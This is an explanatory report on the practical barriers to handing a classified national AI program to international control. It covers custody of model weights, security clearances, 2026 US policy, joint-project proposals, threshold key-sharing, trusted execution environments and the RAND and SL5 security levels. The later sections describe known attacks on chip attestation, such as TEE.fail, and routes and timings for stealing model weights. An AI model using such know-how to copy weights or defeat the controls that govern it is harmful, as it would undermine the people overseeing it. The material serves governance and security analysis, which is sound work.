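# Operational barriers to transferring a classified AI program to international control

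## What would have to change hands

A national AI program is a secret effort to develop AI that one government owns or directs, whether it is run by an agency or by companies under contract. Under some proposals for governing advanced AI, several governments would take control of such a program through an international authority once it had built the leading system. No government is publicly known to have tried this. The operational barriers are the practical problems that would remain after the political leaders had agreed: who holds the files, whose police guard the building, which engineers may enter it, and what the partner governments may read.

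### The parts of a program

A large AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the code that runs them, and enough chips can run the model without the maker's help or permission. Sending the weights leaves the original file in place, so the sender gives them up only by deleting every other copy, including backups and the versions that engineers save during training.

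An outsider would learn much more from the code and data used to train a model than from the code that runs it. The training data includes text, images, human ratings of answers, and practice tasks. An authority that received only the weights and the running code could use the model but would struggle to build its successor. The data may also be hard to transfer, because publishers license some of it for stated purposes and an intelligence agency that contributed its own files may object to other governments reading them.

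Research findings are what the staff learned, such as which methods worked, which expensive training runs failed, and what dangerous abilities the testers found. Once a partner government has read a finding, nobody can take it back. Chips and buildings, by contrast, stay where they are, and only one party can occupy them at a time. Legal ownership can change in an afternoon, but the machines will still draw power from the grid of the host state, the country where they are located. Staff are even harder to transfer, because any engineer may resign, even though an employer can sometimes assign a contract to a new employer, and much of what makes a program work exists only in engineers' heads.

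The US government's own inventory is narrower, leaving out people and research findings. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in military and intelligence work, defines an "AI technology stack" that runs from chips, servers, cloud services and networks through data pipelines to models, the security measures around them, and applications. The security layer matters in a transfer because a government that hands over weights also has to explain how it guarded them, and that explanation would help a thief steal anything else it guards the same way.

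### Four things that can pass separately

Transferring a program to an international authority can involve four separate things, and a treaty could give each to a different holder. Legal ownership is the title a court would recognize, with the right to sell, license or destroy what is owned. Custody is physical and technical possession of the weights or the hardware. The power to decide on use covers what the model may do, for whom, and whether to train a bigger one. Access to outputs is the ability to query the model or to read the answers others received.

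American practice already separates ownership of AI systems from their use. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, an assessment by former national security officials Nguyen and Horowitz, describes agencies that rely on chips and models they neither built nor own. The agencies receive the outputs, while the companies retain ownership. NSPM-11 shifts part of the control over use to the government by contract, requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

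A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lies behind that clause. Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, one on lethal autonomous weapons and one on domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model in any lawful way. When Anthropic held out, the department formally labeled the company a supply chain risk and took its business to competitors. Nguyen and Horowitz interpret the dispute as being about who controls a deployed system and what the system may lawfully do. The clause gives the government control but does not settle who decides what is lawful, which could be the company, the executive, the courts or Congress. Under an international authority there would be more candidates, because every member state has its own courts and legislature.

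Access can also be transferred with almost nothing else. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a framework under which developers voluntarily give the federal government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not transfer ownership or require developers to hand over weights. Proposals for joint control also divide what would be transferred. Under the proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), countries other than the US would have real influence over only a few decisions.

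Custody probably matters most when the parties fall out, because a government that holds the weights and the chips can run the model whatever legal claim the other owners have. Members that share ownership and voting rights but leave the files in one country therefore rely on that country's good faith, or on technical safeguards that make misuse difficult or visible. Custody loses value over time. A leading model may fall behind within months, and by then the power to decide on the next training run is worth more than possession of the old weights.

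### Secrecy, clearance and export rules

Classification is an official's decision that information needs protection because its release could damage national security. The US has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in order of increasing expected damage. A security clearance is a government's finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. To see a particular document, the person must also need it for their work, a requirement called "need to know". A government does not have to accept another government's clearances unless the two have agreed to honor each other's.

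Nuclear information follows a stricter rule. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, facts about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their explosive material are Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it is created, without an official having to classify it. The category does not cover AI as such, but it would probably cover a model trained on the weapons laboratories' files, and it might cover an answer in which a model worked out part of a weapon design.

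Export control applies to technology whether or not it is secret. A government can require a license before anyone sends listed goods, software or know-how abroad. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee.

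None of these regimes replaces the others. An engineer from a partner state might need one agency's permission to read its classified findings, a Commerce Department license to work with the weights, and the Department of Energy's agreement for anything nuclear. Each office could refuse on its own grounds, so a treaty that bound only one of them would not guarantee the engineer access.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

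Private companies hold the leading American models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead. It lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as also developing frontier models, along with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A US national program would therefore first require a handover from companies to the government, by purchase, contract or compulsion. The terms of that handover would limit any later transfer to international control, because the government could pass on only the rights it had acquired.

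The US government's secrets about AI models largely concern its testing of them. Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified process to measure the models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, determines which models count as "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define this term, and warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. By the time of a later transfer, testing alone may therefore have given the government a store of secrets about models whose weights it does not hold.

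NSPM-11, which Trump signed three days after the order, provides more of what a program would need. It allows agencies to develop AI internally where security or mission needs rule out a commercial product. It calls for a plan for high-security computing facilities and a test range, and for exchanges of data and models between agencies. Intelligence and defense officials are to form security partnerships with willing companies, which may include help with vetting staff and protecting data centers. The directive also provides for a classified annex. These measures would make a national program easier to start, but they are not evidence that one exists.

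The framework for reviewing models before release is also secret. In early August the administration declared it complete but declined to disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, described a closed meeting with more than ten companies on 4 August. Only the companies present would learn the details, and models with publicly downloadable weights were exempt for the time being. Participants were still discussing whether to meet again, so the framework may not have been complete. The administration had still not published the text as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

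There is still disagreement about how voluntary the arrangement is. The order expressly bars any reading of its provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress argues that licensing has arrived anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it received approval for a broad launch in July. This suggests that the government had gained real power over releases without owning the models or having custody of them. But much of that power comes from pressure and companies' fear of the next order, and it is hard to see how a government could transfer that to an international authority by treaty.

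The autumn brought little new law. In late September six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described as a continuation of self-regulation. Trump then put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window ending in mid-February 2027, and commissioned a report whose subjects include "model control and accountability". Members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

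Testing has meanwhile moved closer to the president's staff. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI center, an independent division, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In the newest step, on 3 December, the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors, form internal safety-monitoring teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, with minimum internal standards to follow by 31 January. These pledges are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the autumn's measures gives the government ownership or possession of a model.

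### An illustrative case

To illustrate the scale of the barriers, suppose that a national program has trained a 3-trillion-parameter model. All the program's data centers are in one host state, which built the program. It employs 2,000 people, a third of whom are not nationals of the host state. Nine member states, including the host, have agreed to run the program through an international authority.

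At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights of a model with 3 trillion parameters fill 6 terabytes. They fit on a single large commercial drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer them in about 80 minutes. A saved state from which engineers could resume training is larger. One widely used method stores 14 bytes per parameter, or 42 terabytes in total: the two-byte weight, a more precise four-byte copy, and two running averages of four bytes each.

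On the day the treaty takes effect, nine signatures could transfer ownership to the authority, and a voting rule could divide the power to decide on the program's use. Custody would remain with the host, because every chip would still be on its soil. The other eight governments would have access to outputs only after someone had connected them and decided what each was allowed to ask.

The 2,000 staff include about 670 foreign nationals, whom the host has already had to vet or keep away from the most sensitive work. The transfer would extend that problem to everyone, because each employee, dual nationals aside, would be a foreigner to at least eight of the nine governments sharing the secrets. The nine members would need either 36 bilateral agreements on protecting each other's classified information, one for each pair, or a single set of rules that all nine security services were willing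 to trust.

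## Four views on handing over a running program

Almost nobody has written about handing a running classified AI program to international control. Most published proposals start from private companies, or from no program at all, and ask who should own and govern advanced AI. Their differences still matter for a secret program that is already running. Some writers think engineers can build shared control into the system itself. Others would leave the weights with one state and only let its partners use them. A third group would have governments build the system together from the start, so that no secret program ever needs handing over. A fourth would settle for limits that each side can check.

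Much of this writing is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do, and about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.

### Engineering shared control

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most detailed design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought research note of 26 January with a draft treaty attached. The project's nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later as ordinary members. The project would hire one or more companies to build its models and would own the results. Members would need its permission before training any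 very large model of their own.

The design is meant to address two fears. If one country alone controls superintelligence, its leaders might use it to impose a dictatorship on everyone else. If several countries compete, none can risk slowing down when the work becomes dangerous. MacAskill argues that a joint project with a monopoly could pause, and that its members would insist on checks because each would fear the others. The US would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips, and would keep most of the control.

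The voting rules determine how much control each party has. Votes would be allocated by equity, but only governments could vote. The US would hold 52 percent. The other eight founders would share 15 percent, and countries that kept to the rules would share 10 percent, half of it split equally and half by population. Countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Ordinary questions would need only a simple majority, so the US could decide them alone.

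Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or choosing the company that builds it, would need two-thirds of the vote, which leaves the US 14.7 points short. With the votes of all eight other founders, it would have 67 percent, a third of a point more than it needs. But if other governments had bought most of the 23 percent, the US could pass a major decision under the draft treaty with their votes instead, even if every other founder opposed it. Unlike the draft treaty, the main text of MacAskill's note also requires two-thirds of the founders, six of the nine, to agree, so any four founders could block a major decision.

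Selling shares to companies makes the condition even more important. Those shares carry no votes, and leaving them out of the count would raise the US proportion. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, and would reach two-thirds alone. An ally negotiating this treaty should want the founders' rule in the binding text.

The model for all this is Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run a global satellite system. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar told its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The US began in 1964 with 60.1 percent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the US needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. It had to win over at least some Europeans, because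 Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them. The requirement dropped to 8.5 points for budgets, contracts and launches after 60 days of deadlock. In practice members made most decisions unanimously, and in 1973 new agreements capped the US vote at 40 percent.

Intelsat achieved global coverage within five years, so it is decent evidence that weighted voting can work under a dominant member. It is much weaker evidence about handling secrets, because members had free access to the technical data and armed forces set up their own satellite systems.

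A country that hosted all of the project's chips could ignore the other founders' votes, so MacAskill would put half of the computing power in the US and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches that can shut the data centers down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to cooperate to decrypt them. MacAskill says these measures guard against the US taking over the data centers once AGI exists. An American negotiator would surely notice that six allies could decrypt the weights without the US. A program whose data centers were all in one country, like the one in the illustrative case, would also have to build as much capacity abroad as it had at home, or move some of it, to meet the half-and-half rule.

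MacAskill wrote the note as part of research he does not plan to continue, and he expects many of the details to be wrong. He would split the weights only "if technically feasible". He worries that such an unusual body would be bureaucratic, make bad decisions, or concentrate too much power, and that more participants could make secrets harder to keep. He also calls his founding group unjust to most of the world's population. He concedes that many of the ways allies might pressure Washington, such as withholding chipmaking equipment, are far from anything governments would do today. He thinks these would become more plausible if leaders came to expect AI to improve itself very rapidly, but he considers it more likely that leaders will see AI as merely a very big deal.

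### Keeping custody in one state

People who favor national custody worry first about theft, because every additional site, government and foreign employee is another way for the weights to leak. They argue that a single government can guard the program under one chain of command and act quickly in an emergency. Its partners mostly want the model's answers, which they can still get over a connection that the custodian can monitor and cut. National custody is also the least disruptive choice for a program already running, since the files, machines and staff all stay where they are.

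In the best-known version, from 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the US would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought private companies could not withstand Chinese espionage, and that it would be reckless to leave a company's chief executive in command of what Aschenbrenner expected to be the most powerful weapon. The few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and the giant data centers would be in the United States.

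Aschenbrenner imagined the US working with two rings of partners. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other close allies would join a tight alliance like the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their atomic work. Everybody else would receive peaceful benefits in return for not building superintelligence. This outer ring would thus get service without custody. He left open how the inner ring would share control, and complained that hardly anyone had worked on how to organize such a project.

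Also in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) took that recommendation as a reason to plan for a national project, but did not endorse one. Her version has a board of technical experts empowered by Congress to approve or refuse new training runs, a division that prepares for crises such as the theft of the weights, and a team that develops ways to verify international limits. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) repeated the espionage argument more strongly, claiming that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

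People with quite different politics support the idea. Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* calls for a federally chartered, industry-led consortium to complement the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI program of November 2025. From the left, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) objects to leaving a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs.

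Official US policy comes close to offering service only, although it concerns companies' products, not a secret program. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented American technology as the way for allies to gain "sovereign" AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) described the offer as chips, cloud services and models. It also noted that the US endorsed the summit's declaration, which suggests that Washington may accept non-binding cooperation.

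A partner in this arrangement has only as much access as the custodian chooses to give, and events in 2026 make this a practical worry. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September the White House asked both developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, until the US had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted the explanation that the developers are American companies. Britain is about as close an ally as the US has, so other countries can hardly count on better treatment.

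Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, points out that Washington offers sovereignty on its own terms while many countries are trying to depend on it less. If enough of them respond by building their own systems, national custody will have protected one set of weights but encouraged the development of several others.

### Building jointly from the start

Other writers would rather avoid the need for a handover. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership of the US government, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. His closest precedent is the US-led F-35 fighter program, in which allies pay different amounts and receive different degrees of access and technology. He admits that the program is notorious for delays and overspending.

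Part of the case for an allied project is that a large enough data center could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the US cannot make the best chips without firms in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. An allied project would also be harder to use for a surprise attack, because one leader would have to persuade several governments first. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and puts the allied one first on five, including safety and legitimacy. He ranks it second to a national project on security and last on feasibility, which concedes a good deal to people who doubt that governments would ever agree. The rankings are his own judgment and are not based on measurements.

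He expects the US government to make the partnership's decisions, while allies hear about them, object if they wish and leave if they object strongly enough. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect the buildings, networks and staff. His position on custody is therefore close to that of the advocates of a national project. The allies would gain involvement from the first training run. They could query the model centrally or, if security allowed, receive the weights through licensed organizations in their own countries, under international inspection.

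An early start does not completely remove the handover problem either. In the fourth of Belfield's five phases, the partnership absorbs the remaining private and national projects. If one of those were secret and ahead of the partnership, governments would face the transfer they had hoped to avoid.

Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, would spread ownership and leave governments out of management. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI and people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host government still regulates the company and may vet its technical staff. In exchange, it promises not to nationalize the company or force out foreign shareholders. Bostrom prefers this to a new international body because property law is old and well tested, while a treaty organization could take years to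 create and would struggle to keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries. Rival powers could buy shares, which might make them a little less desperate to race.

He also thinks it is fairer than nationalization, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the US. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything, he puts world stock ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A US national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake.

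That comparison assumes that shares bring equal influence, which they might not. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others 1,000, so founders with 0.1% of the shares could match everyone else's votes combined. Bostrom acknowledges that American rules for defense contractors also let the government cap foreign holdings and restrict what foreign investors may vote on or learn. If the work became secret, foreign shareholders could keep their shares and dividends but know nothing about the model. His last resorts are two physical safeguards. Data centers in several countries would give other governments something to seize if the US broke its word, and a device requiring several parties' approval might disable critical hardware remotely.

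An older plan went further than either. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that advanced AI be developed at only one facility in the world, in a neutral location and cut off from the internet. Member countries would ban large training runs everywhere else. Scientists would work in separate compartments, with background checks and monitoring of their private lives. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that including more countries could weaken security, so they suggested that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the research. That is a sensible compromise, though most members would give up their own research in exchange for benefits from a laboratory they could not enter. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

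### Agreeing on limits instead

A fourth group would leave each country's systems where they are and restrict what anyone may build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a model treaty of this kind. The United States and China would form an executive council that acts only by consensus. The council would approve inspections of suspected violations and oversee a technical body that maintains the limits on research and development. That body would have no AI model of its own, so members would not have to divide weights or arrange security clearances for a joint workforce.

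The case for limits depends on being able to verify them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how governments could find each other's AI chips, confirm that known chips were not running a large training job, and verify that a model under test was the real one. Inspectors with access to the buildings could start counting chips immediately. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little to train a large model. Scher and Thiergart judged verification feasible if leaders wanted it enough, but found that most methods still needed years of development. Training spread over many small sites would be especially hard to detect.

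Such agreements also become harder to sustain over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modeled a pause between a leader and a follower. Cooperation lasts while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from the deal. As chips accumulate during the pause, a cheat could reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving others less time to respond. In Gan's example, the pause holds until month 18.9. Verified safety research by both sides extends that to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on the example's assumptions, and the more useful result is that better monitoring prolongs the deal without making it permanent.

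Governments would therefore need a plan for what follows. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a fixed period during which a new organization works out when development could safely resume. Finke considers a global AI project as one condition for relaxing the limits, so an agreement to limit AI might only postpone the question of shared control.

A host with an existing secret program would give up less under limits than under a transfer, because it would keep its weights, chips and staff. It would still have to admit that the program existed and let foreign inspectors near it, and a cap on future training would not affect the model it had already trained. As a partial answer, Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights so well that they cannot leave the data center, then monitoring that data center closely.

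### Five questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how far to trust a single government. Much of the rest is about what is practical, and involves five questions.

1. Can several governments share custody of the weights, so that none of them can run the model alone? MacAskill's design needs this, and without it the allies would be back to relying on the host's good faith.

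2. Can anything bind the host state after the machines are running on its soil? Kill switches, foreign data centers and Bostrom's guarantees against expropriation are all attempts at this. Inspectors checking a limit need an answer as well, because the host can close the gate to them.

3. Can the members vet foreign staff to a standard that every security service accepts, and quickly enough to keep the program running? Advocates of national custody doubt it, and Hausenloy and colleagues half agree with them. Belfield thinks long intelligence partnerships show that close allies can manage it.

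4. Will the originating state release its secret findings to its partners? Without them, members would be voting on whether to deploy a model whose dangers they could not examine. A service arrangement can work with far less disclosure, which is a large part of its appeal to the state that holds the secrets.

5. Will the existing staff stay? MacAskill expects an international project to attract people who would hesitate to work for one government. The same staff might resent the security rules or distrust their new employers.

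## Splitting control of the model weights among states

Nine governments can hold one model jointly if they encrypt its weights and divide the key among themselves. MacAskill's Forethought note would let any six of nine founders decrypt the weights. It does not name a method, but threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, is suitable. It splits a secret so that any group of a set size can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. This works very well for a file in storage. A running model is much harder to share, because chips can only compute with decrypted weights and somebody controls the building where the chips are.

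### A key in nine parts

The members would split the key and not the weights themselves. A typical key is 256 bits long, or 32 bytes, whereas applying Shamir's method to the weights would give every member a share as large as the whole model. A six-of-nine arrangement would work like this:

1. A computer generates a random key, s, and encrypts the weights with it.
2. It chooses a prime number p larger than any possible key and five random numbers, a₁ to a₅, smaller than p. These define the polynomial f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵ (mod p), where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p.
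3. It gives f(1) to the first member, f(2) to the second, and so on up to f(9). Each of these values is a share.
4. It erases the key, the five random numbers and the unencrypted weights.
5. When six members want to run the model, they send their shares to hardware that all nine have approved. The hardware calculates f(0), which equals s, and decrypts the weights without revealing the key to anyone.

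The polynomial has six unknown numbers, so six shares are enough to determine it. If the first six members take part, the key is 6f(1) − 15f(2) + 20f(3) − 15f(4) + 6f(5) − f(6), again mod p. Any other six members would use different multipliers and get the same key. Five members can learn nothing about the key from their shares, however much computing power they have, because for every possible key exactly one polynomial fits those five shares.

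Of the 84 possible groups of six members, 28 exclude the host, so the other eight members can decrypt the weights without it. Any four members can block decryption by withholding their shares. A host that disliked this arrangement could ask for a second layer of encryption with a key that it alone held, and let the other eight share the first key with a threshold of five. Decrypting the weights would then require the host and any five other members. Both arrangements work equally well mathematically, but the second would give the host a veto, which its partners would be trying to avoid.

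The eight also need access to the encrypted weights and machines to run them on. If the only encrypted file is in the host's data center, their shares are useless without the host's cooperation. Each member would have to keep an encrypted copy on its own territory, and some would also need approved machines.

The computer that creates the key is another weak spot, because it briefly holds the whole key. Members can use cryptographic methods to generate the key jointly, so that no single machine ever holds all of it. Splitting the key does not affect copies of the weights made before the transfer, which the host could run without the other members' approval.

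### Running the model exposes it

Once the chips have decrypted the weights, the shares are no longer needed. The model could answer questions for months on a single approval, so the threshold controls whether it is switched on but has little effect on how it is used afterwards. The members could program the hardware to require fresh approval every week, but they would be relying on that hardware to enforce the rule and to keep the weights from its operators.

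Engineers often compress a model to one byte per parameter to run it, which would halve the illustrative model's 6 terabytes to 3, or 24 trillion bits. Copying that file over a network at 10 gigabits per second would take 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes. The assumed size is reasonable, since *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, already put the weights of leading models in the terabytes.

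### Chips that hide data from their operator

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip meant to run code and hold data that the machine's operator cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Intel processors and Nvidia's AI chips do this together. The hardware encrypts the processor's memory with keys that the machine's main software never has, and detects tampering. It also encrypts the connections between the processor and the AI chips, and among the AI chips.

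A remote party can check the setup through attestation, a signed report from the hardware identifying itself and the software it is running. The Nvidia chip releases session keys only after the reports pass. In the nine-state scheme, each government would check the reports before sending its share, encrypted so that only that hardware could open it.

Companies already want this technique for commercial reasons. It could let a developer run a secret model on a customer's servers and keep control of the weights, which is close to what the eight partners would want from the host. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked the technique fourth among the most important ways to improve AI security. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have published design principles for such systems that cover the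 secrecy of both the model and users' data. But Gekker and colleagues found a substantial gap between demonstrations and working products. Most efforts deal with answering questions, not training, and there is no common standard for attestation across manufacturers' hardware.

Researchers have also broken these protections repeatedly. In one kind of attack, someone with access to the machine places a device between the processor and its memory and studies the encrypted traffic. The TEE.fail attack did this to recent Intel and AMD systems. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail let attackers extract a secret key that Intel's attestation depends on. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also defeats the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the processor beside them.

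A host that could forge attestation reports could make an ordinary computer look like approved hardware. Six of the nine member governments would then send their shares of the key to a machine that revealed the full key to the host, even though every member except the host had followed the rules.

Intel (2025) responded to TEE.fail by repeating that its protection does not cover such physical attacks, and AMD took the same position. This exclusion is reasonable for a bank renting cloud servers, which mostly fears hackers and dishonest administrators. The protection is much less reassuring when the suspected party owns the building and can spend months alone with the machines.

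Some attacks do not require physical access to the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* demonstrated a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which an AMD server processor derives its attestation key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, cites attacks presented at the same leading security conference in 2024, 2025 and 2026. AMD has fixed some of the weaknesses, but members would be unwise to assume that researchers or intelligence agencies will not find more.

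One proposed alternative is a secure weight module, which is tamper-resistant hardware designed specifically to protect weights. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it eighth in importance. RAND had recommended a similar device in 2024, modeled on the hardware security modules that let banks use secret keys without anyone being able to read them. Such a module could accept questions and return answers but have no command for exporting the weights, and it could require six valid shares to start. The members would still have to trust whoever designed and manufactured it, so they would probably want to inspect the design and take apart modules chosen at random.

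### Giving each member part of the model

The members could instead divide the model so that no country has all of it. Large models consist of layers, so each country could run a block of layers on its own machines and pass the results to the next. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to stop a participant from collecting the blocks one at a time.

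At intervals, the system changes the weights of neighboring blocks in ways that cancel out. If V is the last weight matrix of one block and U the first of the next, the system picks a random invertible matrix T and replaces V with VT and U with T⁻¹U. Since VT × T⁻¹U = VU, the model gives the same answers. But a block copied before a change no longer works with a neighboring block copied after it. On two models of about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on performance. A change every 30 seconds made answers 3 percent slower and used 10 percent more chip memory. An attacker who tried to repair a mismatched set of blocks by further training needed at least 60 percent of the data required to train the model from scratch.

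Those are good results, but they assume that an attacker controls only a small fraction of the machines. A host with all of them could copy every block at the same moment, when the blocks still fit together. A host with half of them, as the US would have in MacAskill's design, could probably do the same if it ran a copy of each block. The models tested were also thousands of times smaller than the one in the illustrative case.

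Dividing a model is also a poor substitute for a six-of-nine vote. If each country held the only copy of one block, any single country could stop the model from running. To let every group of six run it while denying every group of five a full set, engineers would have to cut it into 126 pieces and give each piece to a different set of four countries. Every group of five would then be missing exactly one piece. Five shares of a key that requires six are useless, but five governments with 125 of the model's 126 pieces would have nearly the whole model and could probably train a replacement for the missing piece.

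### Security levels and the SL5 standard

Most work on protecting model weights concerns theft by outsiders. RAND's 2024 report identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers |
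| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, trusted execution environments |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best state hackers. But by August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* had concluded that engineers could already build SL5 facilities for running trained models, using proven technologies such as one-way data links. These facilities would require limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted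 physical access. An international authority could perhaps accept those limits for a finished model, but not easily for a research program that changes its code every day.

Current practice is well below this. A RAND report on protecting research insights suggests that most leading developers may already use measures like those at the lower security levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that best practice does not reach SL5, and that on the present path companies will probably automate AI research before reaching it.

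The task force published a first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The weights would be kept in "Weight Enclaves", groups of machines cut off even from the rest of the developer's isolated network. Only tested and signed code could run there. Each enclave would occupy a single facility and have no network connection to any other enclave.

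A hardware limit on outgoing data would make theft slow even if every other defense failed. The draft does not specify a speed, but at 1 megabit per second, sending out 3 terabytes would take about 278 days. Engineers who needed to move more data than the limit allowed would have to carry it on encrypted drives.

The buildings would follow the rules for American intelligence facilities, with radio shielding, interlocking doors and no wireless devices. At least two people from the highest of the standard's five staff tiers would have to be present at all times. The AI chips would control their own memory, block access by the host computer, and resist tampering. Two people would have to approve important operations on the weights, which the developer could enforce by splitting a key between them. This rule is already a form of shared control, which an international authority could extend from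 two employees to six governments.

Existing chips do not meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a trusted execution environment in the neighboring processor to isolate their memory and check code. New hardware protections take years to develop, which is partly why the draft focuses on preparations that developers must start early. The goal is for SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, and for a developer to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

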